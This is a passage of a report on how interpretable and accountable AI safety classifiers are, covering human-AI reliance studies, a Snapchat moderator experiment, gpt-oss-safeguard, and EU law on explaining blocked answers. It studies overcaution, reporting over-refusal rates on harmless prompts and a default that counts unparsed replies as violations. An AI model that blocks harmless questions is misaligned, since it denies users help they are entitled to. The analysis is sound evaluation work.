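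An auditor would ask how often the classifier blocks harmless medical questions, and whether the rate is higher in some languages or for some groups. Testing can answer this for all three designs, as London and Krishnan would point out. The concept scores and written reasons would help the auditor decide which kinds of questions to test, and the probe's token scores would help a little. But Gomez and colleagues note that people cannot detect arbitrary decisions by testing a deployed classifier, because these depend on choices made during training. The auditor would need several retrained versions of the classifier to find out whether a different random seed would have let the question through.

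### Experiments on catching a model's mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people who can see how a model works are better at noticing its mistakes. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices in New York with a model's help. Some saw the model's formula, and others saw only its predictions. In most of the experiments, the model used two inputs for some people and eight for others. The predictions were the same for everyone, so any difference in behavior came from how the researchers presented the model.

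People who saw the two-input formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people with the eight-input black box did, even though following them more closely would have made their estimates more accurate.

The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. In three of the four experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted them from the unusual combination of rooms. The disadvantage disappeared in the third experiment, where people priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model. It also largely disappeared in the fourth when a warning pointed out the unusual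 combination.

The formula still helped the researchers, who came up with the misleading apartments by looking at its coefficients and noticing how much it would overvalue bathrooms. They write that this would have been harder with a black box. They were like engineers with time to look for faults, while the participants were more like reviewers working through a queue. The participants were also members of the public using one simple model, so experts might do better.

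In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) studied how accurate people and an AI system are together. In several earlier studies, explanations had made people more accurate, but the AI system alone did better than the people using it, so they could improve just by agreeing with it more. In one of those studies, the AI system alone was right about fake hotel reviews 87% of the time, while people spotted them 51% of the time alone and 75% with its help.

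Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI system were about equally accurate, and recruited 1,626 participants. In one task, participants decided whether beer reviews were positive or negative. Accuracy was as follows:

| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 82% |
| AI system alone | 84% |
| People who saw the system's answer and confidence | 89% |
| People who also saw highlighted words | 88% |

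Adding LIME highlights to the confidence score did not improve accuracy. Explanations also made no significant difference to overall accuracy on book reviews or law-school admission questions. Phrases picked out by a person worked no better than the automatic highlights.

Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer, whether it was right or wrong. When the system was wrong, explaining its preferred answer lowered people's accuracy on the beer reviews and the admission questions, but raised it on the book reviews, possibly because most people could easily see the system's mistakes there.

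More agreement with the classifier could be a problem for safety reviewers because so many flags are wrong. In the first section's hypothetical day, 80 of the flagged prompts are harmful and 99 are harmless. If explanations led reviewers to uphold an extra 5% of the flags in each group, they would correctly block four more harmful prompts and wrongly block about five more harmless ones.

Newer studies of AI assistance have found similar problems. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people predicted incomes and repeat offenses with the help of an AI model, and some also read analyses written by a language model. The analyses did not significantly change people's accuracy or how often they accepted wrong predictions, whether the analyses were shown all at once or one by one.

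*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 items on which an AI model had low confidence. Seeing the model's top two answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on items the model got right. On items it got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. This gap did not appear when people answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answers. A company could try something similar by asking its reviewers "Does someone need urgent help?" before showing them the classifier's flag. A concept bottleneck would already supply a list of such questions.

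Whether people answer before or after they see the AI system's answer may also affect how well these studies apply to moderation. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure whether people rely on AI when they should, counts 20 uses of a sequential procedure and four of a concurrent one. In sequential studies, people usually give their own answer first. Reviewers of flagged content typically see the flag from the start, which is closer to the conditions in which seeing the formula made people worse at correcting mistakes.

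### Twenty-five Snapchat moderators

Most of these participants were not professionals, but Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, recruited 25 experienced moderators at Snapchat. Each moderator judged 800 posts with no explanation, 800 with the policy rule that the post supposedly broke, and 800 with labels on the relevant words, such as those that named a group of people or dehumanized it. About 10% of the posts broke no rule, and another 10% broke one but came with a wrong explanation.

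Moderators took an average of 18.14 seconds per post. The labels saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4%, which would add up to 37 hours over 100,000 posts. Showing moderators the policy rule had no measurable effect on their speed. Nine moderators were significantly faster with the labels, 13 showed no clear change and three were slower. All three slower moderators had started with the labeled posts, so they may still have been getting used to the task.

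Neither kind of explanation changed moderators' accuracy, even on posts that broke no rule or had a wrong explanation. This is partly reassuring, because Calabrese and colleagues cite an earlier study in which wrong explanations could persuade crowd workers to change their minds about whether a post was hateful. But the explanations also didn't help moderators catch wrong flags, which is what the person asking about heart pills needs a reviewer to do.

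A real system might save less time. People wrote the labels that served as explanations in this experiment, because the best model available for producing them had an F1 of only 53%. In a survey afterward, 84% of moderators preferred having the labels, and 60% said they had used them consistently, while only 8% said the same of the policy rule. Most had looked at the rule only when in doubt, presumably because they already knew it.

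### Policies in ordinary language

A policy owner can change the written policy for OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard without retraining the model. For example, if the policy prohibits questions about overdoses, the owner can add an exception for people responding to an accident. Everyone from the policy owner to the auditor can read the rule and argue about whether it is sensible.

The policy owner can't read how the model applies the policy. A concept bottleneck has a separate weight for each concept, but a language model processes the whole policy at once, so a new sentence about accidents might also change verdicts on unrelated prompts. The owner can find this out only by running the old and new versions on the same prompts and reading the cases where the verdicts differ. Berlin and Swanda's results suggest that a capable model can apply even a long policy quite consistently, but that a small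 one may not.

Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a program for running the model that returns the verdict and the model's reasoning but no score. Without a score, an operator can't make the classifier slightly stricter by moving a threshold and has to reword the policy instead. Reviewers also don't get a confidence score, which was more useful than highlighted words in Bansal and colleagues' experiment. If the program can't find a verdict in the model's reply, it treats the text as a violation. A formatting error could therefore block a harmless question, while the reviewer sees reasoning for why the question is safe.

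In Mozilla.ai's tests, the model had an F1 of 0.92 on WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts. It wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless prompts in XSTest and 44% of those in OR-Bench. Both sets contain harmless prompts that look harmful, as the question about heart pills does, so the rates on ordinary traffic should be much lower. The page doesn't say which policy Mozilla.ai used, and a different one could change all of the results, so an operator would have to measure the error rates for its own policy.

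A written policy makes it easier to give users a reason for a decision. The company can quote the rule that it believes the prompt broke, and the user can reply that the rule doesn't apply to an accident. Whoever handles the appeal can settle the disagreement by reading the rule and the prompt, without knowing what happened inside the network.

### What European law requires

Article 17 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, requires companies that host users' content to give affected users a "clear and specific statement of reasons" for certain restrictions, such as removing or hiding content because it is illegal or breaks the company's terms (reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*). According to the commentary *Article 17*, the statement must identify the facts the company relied on and disclose any automated decision-making. A company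 could probably meet both requirements with a black-box classifier by quoting the rule and the offending passage and adding that software made the decision.

Article 17 applies only to hosting services, and it isn't clear that AI assistants are hosting services. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The DSA defines online platforms as hosting services but doesn't specify whether search engines are. In *Between search and platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue that search engines are hosting services because they store users' queries and use them to personalize results, though they acknowledge that scholars disagree about how to classify them. They also argue that ChatGPT resembles a platform because people can share custom versions of it, called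 GPTs. That argument is getting weaker, since OpenAI plans to retire custom GPTs (*Appealing a GPT restricted from sharing*).

Even if ChatGPT is a hosting service, a blocked question may not count as a restriction under Article 17. The company has withheld its own answer, but it hasn't removed or hidden anything the user provided. A lawyer could argue that refusing to answer suspends part of the service, but that argument seems weak for a single question.

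OpenAI's reports under the DSA focus on other kinds of decisions. For ChatGPT, the report for 2024 covers account terminations and the moderation of particular features, such as links to shared conversations. It says that OpenAI generally lets users appeal a termination and that a person reviews the appeal. The *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says that users can challenge "certain moderation decisions". The page *Transparency and content moderation* says only that OpenAI "may notify" users of its reasons when it acts against them. Users therefore have a much better claim to an explanation when OpenAI terminates their account than when it blocks an answer.

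The EU AI Act doesn't clearly fill this gap. As adopted in 2024, Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some important decisions made with AI systems that the Act lists as high-risk, in areas such as hiring and credit. The list doesn't include filtering a chatbot's answers. The Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. They may use safety classifiers to do this, but the requirement doesn't oblige them to tell users why a classifier blocked a question.

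By January 2027, OpenAI must comply with the EU Digital Services Act's extra duties for very large search engines, which include assessing risks to fundamental rights and to users' physical and mental well-being. The company must also undergo independent audits, and vetted researchers will be able to request data for studying systemic risks (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). Publishing everything about a classifier could help people evade it, but auditors and vetted researchers can get access to details that aren't public.

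It isn't clear how much of ChatGPT they will be able to examine. The designation is based on its search function, which had about 185.6 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2026, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page, but many conversations involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI would also have to assess, but the Commission hasn't decided.

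If auditors get access to the safety classifiers, they could start by asking for error rates. OpenAI's report for 2024 has a section on accuracy and possible rates of error. There, OpenAI says a new version of its moderation model improved by 42% on an internal test, but the report doesn't give a false positive rate.
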